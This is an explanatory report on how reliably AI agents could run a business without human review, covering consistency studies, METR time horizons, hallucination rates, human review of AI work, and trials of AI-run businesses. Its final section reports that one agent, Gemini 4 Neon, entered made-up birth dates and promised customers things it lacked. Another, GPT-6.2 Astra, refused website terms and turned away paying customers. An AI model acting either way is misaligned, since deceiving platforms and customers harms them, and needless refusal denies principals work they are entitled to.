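In medicine, *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) tested whether a patient's register, or style of speech, affects a model's answers. It made 115,200 calls to eight models, including the recent DeepSeek V4.1 flash, in Chinese and English, and found no effect. For every model in both languages, answers to patients who spoke differently were as similar to each other as repeated answers to the same patient. Without the repeats, a researcher could mistake ordinary variation between answers for an effect of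 style. The models varied noticeably even on exact repeats. Similarity between repeated answers in English ranged from 0.54 for DeepSeek V4.1 flash to 0.71 for MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model. These figures compare whole texts, and two differently worded answers may contain the same diagnosis.

### Language models compared with professionals

Several recent studies compare how consistently language models and people make the same legal judgments. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), 123 retired judges and models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. They were also closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were, which the study interprets as a sign of accuracy because nobody knows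 the correct sentence.

The second result is weaker than it sounds because any system that gives a typical sentence for the offense will be closer to the average than most individual judges, even if it ignores the details of the case. Two cases are also too few to show how well the models distinguish a more serious crime from a less serious one. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study, partly fills this gap with real cases. The models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts' and were consistent across repeated runs and across models.

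The design of such comparisons also tends to favor the models. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) found less variation in models' ratings than in people's, but it notes that the human ratings came from people with different backgrounds, while the researchers had prompted the same model many times. In the earlier sentencing example, total noise was 20 and occasion noise was 8, so a model that varied exactly as much from day to day as a typical judge would still appear 60% less noisy than the group of judges. To learn whether a model is steadier than a person, researchers would have to give the same person the same case twice.

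However, the group may be the right comparison for a defendant who could have been assigned to any of the 123 judges. A court that used one model would remove the differences between judges, but it would expose every defendant to the same leanings, as a single judge would. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* found that models were more consistent than human mock jurors but had similar biases, particularly against White defendants and in cases with multiple accusations.

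Replacing people with a model may also change what decisions depend on. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that an earlier experiment had given to 31 US federal judges. They varied whether the lower court had followed precedent and how sympathetically the case materials portrayed the defendant. Precedent strongly affected the model's decision, but sympathy did not. A judge or a model could respond to either factor in the same way every time, so such a response is not noise.

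Consistency can also fail within a single assessment. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026), human experts and language models rated how well people with neurodevelopmental disorders could function and decided whether they should receive disability benefits. The ratings and decisions were not significantly related in either group, although we would expect assessors to grant benefits more often when they saw more severe difficulties. A model could score perfectly for outcome consistency by repeating the same rating and decision on every run, even if its decisions were unrelated to its ratings.

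## Experiments on uneven ability and long tasks

Running one task many times shows how much an AI agent's performance on that task varies, but a business depends on many different tasks. AI does some of them very well and fails at others that look equally easy. A firm that automates all its work therefore needs to know how well the system does on its worst tasks and how errors add up over a long job.

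### How one weak task limits an operation

Suppose that filling an order takes ten tasks, and the order is wrong if any of them fails. An AI system succeeds 99% of the time at nine of the tasks, but only 25% of the time at the tenth. If the failures are independent, the share of orders it fills correctly is

0.99⁹ × 0.25 ≈ 0.23.

The share of orders filled correctly would rise only to 25% if the system did the nine good tasks perfectly, but it would double if the success rate on the tenth task rose from 25% to 50%. The system's average success rate over the ten tasks is 91.6%. A system that succeeded 91.6% of the time at every task would fill about 42% of orders correctly, so for the same average, uneven ability makes the whole operation less reliable.

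Uneven ability also adds variance when only some orders involve the weak task, because customers with similar orders then get very different results. The firm could give the weak task to a person, but it first has to find out which task is weak.

### The consultant experiment

The idea of a "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* uses the phrase to describe how AI assistance improves performance on some tasks and worsens it on others that seem similarly difficult, even within the same workflow. The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

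One set of 18 tasks, inside the frontier, involved developing a new product and planning its launch. According to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work of 40% higher quality. The other task, outside the frontier, was a business case that the researchers designed for GPT-4 to get wrong. To solve it, consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with remarks from interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of them reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

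These consultants were experienced at this kind of work, and most could have solved the case without AI. AI must have misled many of those who used it, so they evidently could not tell that this task was different. Harvard D3 concludes that polished output is not the same as sound reasoning. But because the researchers chose the case to defeat the model, the result shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are. The experiment also tested people working with AI, so it gives no error rate for AI working alone.

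Models have improved a great deal since then, and a current one could probably solve that business case. But recent figures suggest that their abilities are still uneven.

### Success rates in late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of new models for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved inference code, the software that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports the latter as a 75% failure rate in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

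A manager who had seen the agents monitor training runs might well have trusted them with the inference code too. These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, which may be easier or harder than the researchers' other work. The figures also include no human comparison, and a colleague given the same tasks would sometimes fail too.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It works best in fields such as coding and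 mathematics, where software can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is hard to define or takes long to confirm.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

An agent that admits it cannot do something gives the firm a chance to pass the case to a person, but one that guesses may send a wrong answer straight to the customer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with questions about facts in fields such as business, law and health. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

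wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate covers only questions the model did not answer correctly. In the fall of 2026, it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The rate also varied with the effort setting, from 4% at medium effort to 11% at high effort for Gemini 4 Carbon.

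Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, but it still often guessed when it did not know the answer. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must have answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. A model that knew half the answers and guessed on 4% of the rest would be wrong on only 2% of all questions, making it less useful but safer to leave unattended. An agent that can look facts up in the firm's own records may guess less than models did in these tests of memory.

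Other hallucination figures are not comparable with these. OpenAI uses its own measure, and Fortune (2026) found that the company's launch post for the earlier GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and then, a few hours later, 2%.

In tests of office work, the scoring method can matter as much as the tasks. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal test by the company Harvey, with 120 tasks from 24 practice areas. A document with a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other criterion, much as one invented precedent can ruin a brief. Its GDPval-AA test covers 44 occupations and rates models by blind comparisons between pairs of answers. These ratings show which model's work judges prefer, but not how often the work is good enough to send to a client, which a firm considering autonomous operation needs to know.

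### How METR measures long tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well AI handles longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

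To estimate the horizon, METR has agents attempt about 230 tasks several times each, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do the same tasks and takes an average of their successful times. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to task length. METR (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at any success rate p as

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

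where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a small β, the 80% horizon is far shorter than the 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* considers the 80% figure more useful for deciding how much work an agent can do without review. Even so, few firms would accept that one payroll in five was wrong.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports a 50% time horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), citing METR's results, reports that GPT-5, from August 2025, reached 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%.

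The newest horizon estimates are very uncertain because METR has few tasks long enough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR introduced longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

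The growth of the time horizon is better established than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data treating the human task times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

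### If every step were equally risky

The chance of completing a 100-step job is calculated the same way as the chance of succeeding at one task 100 times in a row. If the agent gets each step right with probability 0.99 and nobody corrects any errors, the whole job succeeds only 37% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to time. If the agent is equally likely to make a fatal error in every minute of work, its success rate on a task of length t is

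2^(−t/h),

where h is again the 50% horizon. A model with a 24-hour horizon at 50% would then have a horizon of about 7.7 hours at 80% and only 21 minutes at 99%. On this assumption, a firm that needed 99% reliability could not give the model even half an hour's work without a check.

This would change quickly if progress continued. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as those at lower rates, because its 50% and 80% trends are very similar. Going from a 21-minute horizon to a 24-hour one takes about six doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, as Newsroom America reports, that would take about two years.

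### Whether the failure rate is constant

METR's own estimates allow a simple test of this assumption.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 2 hours 17 minutes | about 12 hours |
| 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant | 44 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| 80% horizon according to METR | 25 minutes | just over 1 hour |

Both models fail on shorter tasks more often than a constant failure rate predicts. With a constant rate, Opus 4.6 would succeed on 94% of one-hour tasks, but METR's curve gives about 80%.

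Part of the difference comes from occasional failures on tasks that should be very easy. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. That is much closer to the 80% horizon of 2.9 hours that a constant failure rate would predict. Because of these failures, even a firm that gives its agents only short tasks cannot count on near-perfect results.

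The assumption that failures come at a constant rate fits tasks of intermediate length less well. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. At a constant failure rate, an agent that succeeded on 80% of two-minute tasks would succeed on fewer than 4% of thirty-minute tasks.

Failures also cluster by task. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data ended with all successes or all failures. About 60% should have if runs were independent once we know how long a task takes. In a similar example from METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would have gotten the same result six times in a row on only 3%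 of tasks.

Much of what looks like a random chance of failure on long tasks is therefore uneven ability, and this makes the average success rate a poor guide to whole jobs. Consider three agents that each get 99% of steps right, in jobs of 100 steps:

- If the failures are independent, 37% of jobs succeed.
- If every job contains one step that the agent always gets wrong, no job succeeds.
- If the agent fails every step of one job in a hundred and makes no errors in the others, 99% of jobs succeed.

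The second agent seems the worst but may be the easiest to fix, since only one step needs a person.

Results from inside companies suggest that long horizons on tests don't carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. For the same models, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. If the failure rate were constant, the 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks would imply an 80% horizon of roughly 35 to 70 minutes, so assuming a constant rate is too optimistic here as well.

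Naam's comparison relies on horizons estimated from a general index of AI capability rather than measured directly by METR. Some of the in-house tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. But METR notes that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that agents do worse on messier tasks.

### Agents that repair their errors

The 37% figure assumes that nobody corrects errors, an assumption that would make human work look unreliable too. METR cites research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. At those rates, a person would complete 100 steps without an error only 37% to 61% of the time. Human organizations complete long jobs because people notice and fix many of their mistakes.

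Agents can do this too. If an agent gets a step right with probability s, and notices and repairs a fraction r of its errors, the step ends correctly with probability

s + (1 − s) × r.

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps at 99% each |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

METR's horizons already include such repairs. A typical long task in its tests is debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new problem. If we count every minute of a 12-hour task as one step, an agent that succeeds half the time gets through 99.9% of the steps without making an error it fails to repair. It may make many more errors that it does repair.

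Agents repair errors best when something shows that an error has occurred and they can still undo it. A program crash is an obvious signal, but a false statement in a market report gives none. An agent that guesses when it lacks the facts may therefore have no reason to go back and check. It may also be unable to recover a payment to the wrong account, even if it notices the mistake at once.

Retrying helps only with tasks the agent can sometimes do. If an agent succeeds on half of its attempts and a reliable test picks out a good result, three attempts raise its success rate to 87.5%. But in METR's example, GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the tasks, so even with a perfect test and many attempts, it would probably complete only about two thirds of the tasks. The test would still let the firm decline the remaining third, or give them to a person, before a customer received bad work.

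## Experiments on human review of AI work

Whether human review makes an AI system's results more reliable depends on how many errors the reviewer catches and how many correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes.

### When a reviewer adds errors

Suppose an AI system gets 2% of cases wrong, and a reviewer catches half of these errors but wrongly overturns 1.5% of the correct outputs. In 10,000 cases, the AI makes 200 errors. The reviewer corrects 100 of them but wrongly overturns 147 of the 9,800 correct outputs, which leaves 247 errors. The review raises the error rate from 2% to about 2.5%, and the firm also has to pay for it.

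If the AI errs with probability e, and the reviewer catches a share c of the errors and overturns a share f of the correct outputs, the final error rate is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f.

The reviewer in this example reduces errors only if the AI's own error rate is above about 2.9%. The same reviewer would reduce an error rate of 10% to about 6.4%. As the AI improves, a reviewer who used to reduce errors can start to add them, even if the reviewer is as good as before.

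Expecting reviewers to catch half of the errors may be optimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Reviewers can also overturn far more than 1.5% of correct outputs. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to detect deception with advice from a model that was about 90% accurate. They were right only 76% of the time, so they must have rejected at least 13 of the model's correct judgments in every 100 cases. However, people are bad at spotting lies, and reviewers who know their field should do better.

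### The meta-analysis of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most resemble human review.

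Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g (roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.64. But they did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, with open-ended answers | +0.19 (could be chance) |
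| People were better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The last row matters most for autonomous operation, because a firm is most likely to consider removing the reviewer where the AI is already better than the reviewer. In those experiments, the person made the results worse by about half a standard deviation.

One of the studies shows how this can happen, using several tasks with the same AI accuracy and the same kind of participants. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

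Results varied greatly around the average, and researchers may have chosen tasks that are unlike ordinary work. Comparing the combination with whichever of the human or the AI does better alone is also a demanding test, since a firm may not know in advance which one that is. Most participants also had little chance to learn. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included conditions in which people found out whether their decisions were right. An employer could give reviewers this feedback, at least in work where the right answer eventually becomes known.

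### Results with stronger models

Most of those experiments used older AI systems, such as image classifiers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the earlier one, so it does not show that review has become more harmful. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although this is only a correlation.

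People can improve on AI only where they are right and it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested leading models and found that this was true of only 8.9% of the items. A perfect method of choosing between the human and AI answers could therefore have gained at most 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone. The researchers' method, which chose by confidence, gained 0.4 points.

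*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that teams of people and AI answered 81.7% of questions correctly, more than the people alone (a little over a third) or the best AI on the team (about three quarters). Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI systems' answers. The people seem to have contributed mainly by choosing well between two AI answers, which is a different task from checking a single one.

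### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

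| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Differences in skill cannot explain the drop in accuracy, because the same radiologists saw both right and wrong suggestions. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group followed bad advice often enough to misread more than half of the mammograms that came with it. The suggestions were wrong much more often than a hospital would tolerate, and no real patient depended on the answers, so the effect may differ in size in practice.

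The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labeling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A review screen with one button to approve and a long form to reject would presumably encourage the same behavior.

Some reviewers rely too little on AI because they want to look independent. In the workplace experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), the AI was 85% accurate, better than any of the workers alone. With its help, some workers did better than 85%, but about a quarter of those workers no longer did when others could see how much they relied on the AI.

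### Loss of vigilance

People looking for something miss it more often when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied the share of targets among the cases people labeled. In one condition where 10% of the cases were targets, people missed more than half of the targets.

Adding reviewers made the miss rate worse. If each reviewer independently misses 55% of errors, a majority vote of three misses 57%. A firm would catch more errors by investigating any case that even one reviewer flags, though it would also get more false alarms. If an AI errs on 2% of cases, its errors are five times rarer than the targets in that experiment.

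Better AI can also directly reduce reviewers' effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 resumes and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the resumes and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI. When a firm upgrades its model, its reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

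### Loss of skill

A reviewer who no longer does the work may gradually lose the ability to judge it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, polyps that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Changes in the patients or the workload could also explain some of the decline.

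A later trial, designed to test for such a loss, did not find one. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 29.7% of colonoscopies before they had AI and 30.0% after it was taken away. Given the margin of error, a decline as large as the one in the earlier study is unlikely. But the doctors used AI for an average of only about 130 colonoscopies each, so skill might still fade over years of use.

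New staff may face a greater risk because they may never acquire the skill. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. People who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and those who had put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more. A firm that automates its junior jobs could run out of competent reviewers when the current ones retire.

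### What review adds in breast cancer screening

The largest studies of review in ordinary work come from breast cancer screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women in Germany, where two radiologists normally read each examination. Radiologists could use software that marked examinations as "normal" when it predicted that they were very unlikely to show cancer. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software, compared with 5.7 without it.

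Radiologists still read the examinations that the AI marked normal, so the results show what human review added. Of about 155,000 such examinations, radiologists sent 8,032 to a meeting of colleagues, which called back 1,905 women for more tests. Twenty of these women had cancer, so the review caught 20 of the AI's errors and caused 1,885 false alarms. This increased the total number of errors, but a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary test.

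Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations marked normal. Cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of the 17.6% found when radiologists read them. The number of women called back would have been 15.0% lower than without AI. This estimate may understate the value of careful review, because radiologists saw the "normal" mark and typically spent only 16 seconds on these examinations. The study was not randomized, and some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software.

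The software also checked the radiologists' work. When a radiologist saw nothing suspicious in an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted a second look. The alert appeared 2,233 times and led to the discovery of 204 cancers, ten times as many as radiologists found by reviewing examinations the AI had labeled "normal".

Suppose that, in the earlier example, 10 of the AI's 200 errors are severe and cost $10,000 each, while the others cost $100 each. Without review, the errors cost $119,000. A reviewer who catches half of each kind and adds 147 ordinary errors reduces that cost to $74,200, even though the number of errors rises. Review is worth having if it costs less than about $4.50 per case. But if five of the reviewer's 147 new errors were severe, the errors would cost $123,700, and the firm would be better off without review.

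Review can also reveal a flaw that all of a firm's AI copies share. If the flaw affects ten cases, each checked by a different reviewer with a 50% chance of noticing it, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. That chance is higher if the reviewers tend to overlook the same things, as people with automation bias probably would.

### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

A firm can limit the harm from review by sending a person only the cases the AI is likely to get wrong. This works only if the AI's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. Suppose the firm in the example sends 1,000 of its 10,000 cases to the same reviewer. These might include 160 of the AI's 200 errors if its confidence is informative, but only about 20 if it is not.

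| Arrangement | AI errors left | Errors the reviewer adds | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Review of every case | 100 | 147 | 2.5% |
| Referral with uninformative confidence | 190 | 15 | 2.05% |
| Referral with informative confidence | 120 | 13 | 1.3% |

The firm gets by far the best result, with a tenth of the reviewing work, when confidence is informative, but it gains nothing from the review when confidence is uninformative. The Princeton tests suggest that uninformative confidence is a real obstacle, since the agents' confidence on open-ended questions has barely become better at distinguishing successes from failures.

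Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested referral in a fact-checking experiment. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates. They used the answers of 1,501 participants to predict that people alone would be right 67.3% of the time, the AI alone 73.3%, and people who saw the AI's estimate for every statement 73.5%. The arrangement with the highest predicted accuracy, 75.1%, let the AI decide unless its estimate was between 33% and 69%, and sent those statements to people. A second experiment confirmed the predicted ranking of the arrangements it tested, and the accuracy of each was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction.

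People helped where the AI was unsure. When its estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time. When it was confident, they did worse than if they had followed it, mostly because they trusted their own information too much. But when Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, referring cases to people was only negligibly better than letting the AI decide everything.

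The Swedish MASAI breast cancer screening trial, which randomized about 106,000 women, used a similar design in which software sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI-supported group had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and that the reading workload fell by 44.2% without a significant increase in false alarms. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse, at 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The trial supports reducing human review, but it did not test autonomous operation because a radiologist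 still read every examination.

Referring a case from an AI to a person can change how that person judges it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients who were short of breath. For conditions the AI had misjudged, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its wrong prediction. When they saw only a notice that the AI had deferred to them, they were right 55% of the time. They also failed to give a needed treatment in 42% of cases, compared with 31% without AI, perhaps because they took the missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong.

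The researchers had used the true diagnoses to identify and withhold the AI's wrong predictions. A real system would not have the true diagnoses, so it would show clinicians some wrong predictions. Clinicians who had used such tools before were much less affected, which suggests that training might help.

In fact-checking experiments reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence, but not when they saw only the search results and passages it had found. A firm could therefore show reviewers the evidence first and ask for their own judgment before revealing the AI's.

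Even a firm that refers very few cases for human review needs people to determine where the limit should be. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) develops rules that release as many AI answers as possible while keeping the error rate among the released answers below a chosen level. The rules depend on experts evaluating a sample of the AI's answers, and the paper proves that any such method requires a minimum amount of expert evaluation. The firm would have to repeat at least some of this evaluation whenever a new model changed how confidence relates to errors.

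## Trials in which AI agents run whole businesses

A firm that removed all human review would depend on its AI agents for everything from choosing a product to answering complaints. Tests of single tasks cannot show how well that would work, because a business also has to find customers, and an early mistake can use up money it needs later. Several companies have therefore given AI agents money and let them run real or simulated businesses. These trials come closest to a direct test of autonomous operation, but most were small and short, and the companies that ran them often sell AI models or services for AI-run firms.

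### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The most recent trial is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which came out on December 5, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 per business. The agents had to come up with their own products and make as much profit as possible in 77 hours. Andon Labs specializes in testing how AI models run businesses. It also owns Pion, the platform for autonomous companies that the trial used, so it would benefit if such companies became popular.

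In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a bank account, a debit card, online payments, web hosting and email, and its agent could start other agents to help. The agents could not send unsolicited messages to strangers. They had to give refunds easily, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something that a customer could not get by asking a chatbot. The rules allowed no human help, but Astra filed 21 requests for it, and Neon completed tasks that the other models sent to a person.

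All 15 businesses lost money.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Revenue | $698 | $0 | $128 |
| Average loss per business | $203 | $89 | $256 |
| Smallest and largest loss | $95 and $503 | $18 and $254 | $130 and $311 |
| Standard deviation of the losses | $171 | $95 | $73 |

Together they took in $826 and lost $2,742. The true losses were larger, because these figures leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon did not publish.

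Businesses run by the same model had very different results. Claude's Same Day Funeral Programs had the highest revenue of the 15 businesses, $338 from two sales, but also the largest loss. Without it, Claude's average loss would have been $128. With only five businesses per model, chance could easily explain why Claude lost more than Astra and less than Neon, though it probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Astra and Neon.

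No people ran businesses under the same rules. The only comparison with people is for advertising, which brought in all 12 sales. Claude turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses run by people. At 4%, with the same spending and average sale, Claude's five businesses would have taken in about $1,640. They spent about $1,710, so they would still have lost a little even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fill. A competent person might well have lost money in those 77 hours too.

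### Losing least by selling nothing

Andon ranked the models by average profit, so Astra won without making a sale. Its advertising came to only $65 per business. It would not agree to websites' terms of service for the businesses it ran, and it took the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Faisal quotes Andon's explanation that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". Andon also thought Astra reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report.

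Astra made no sales in any of its five businesses. This consistency counts as reliable by Hannan and Freeman's definition, even though no customer received anything. Astra's losses were less predictable, since one business accounted for more than half of them. Neon's losses were the highest and, in dollars, the most consistent.

The short contest also favored inactivity, because a business could sell nothing and still have money left at the end. At Astra's rate of loss, $1,000 would last about five weeks, far longer than the trial. Investors might reasonably prefer an agent that recognizes a bad market and stops spending, but Astra gave up before it had learned much about its markets.

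The models also handled the same obstacles differently. Neon needed the least help, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Claude declined to enter a false birth date. Neon thus needed less help partly because it made statements for which a firm would reprimand a human employee. Ranking the models by how rarely they asked for help would make Neon look like the best candidate for autonomous operation.

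### A simulated year with a vending machine

Simulations can cover longer periods and be run repeatedly. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds suppliers, bargains by email, sets prices and moves stock. Some suppliers try to cheat it, trusted ones may close, and customers may demand refunds. The model goes bankrupt if it cannot pay a $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the final bank balance.

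The leaderboard in September 2026 gave these averages over five runs:

| Model | Average final balance | Spread as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 ± $373 | 5% |

If the figure after the ± sign is a standard deviation, the best models now finish a simulated year with fairly steady profits. If it is the standard error of the mean, profits vary about 2.2 times as much from run to run as that figure suggests.

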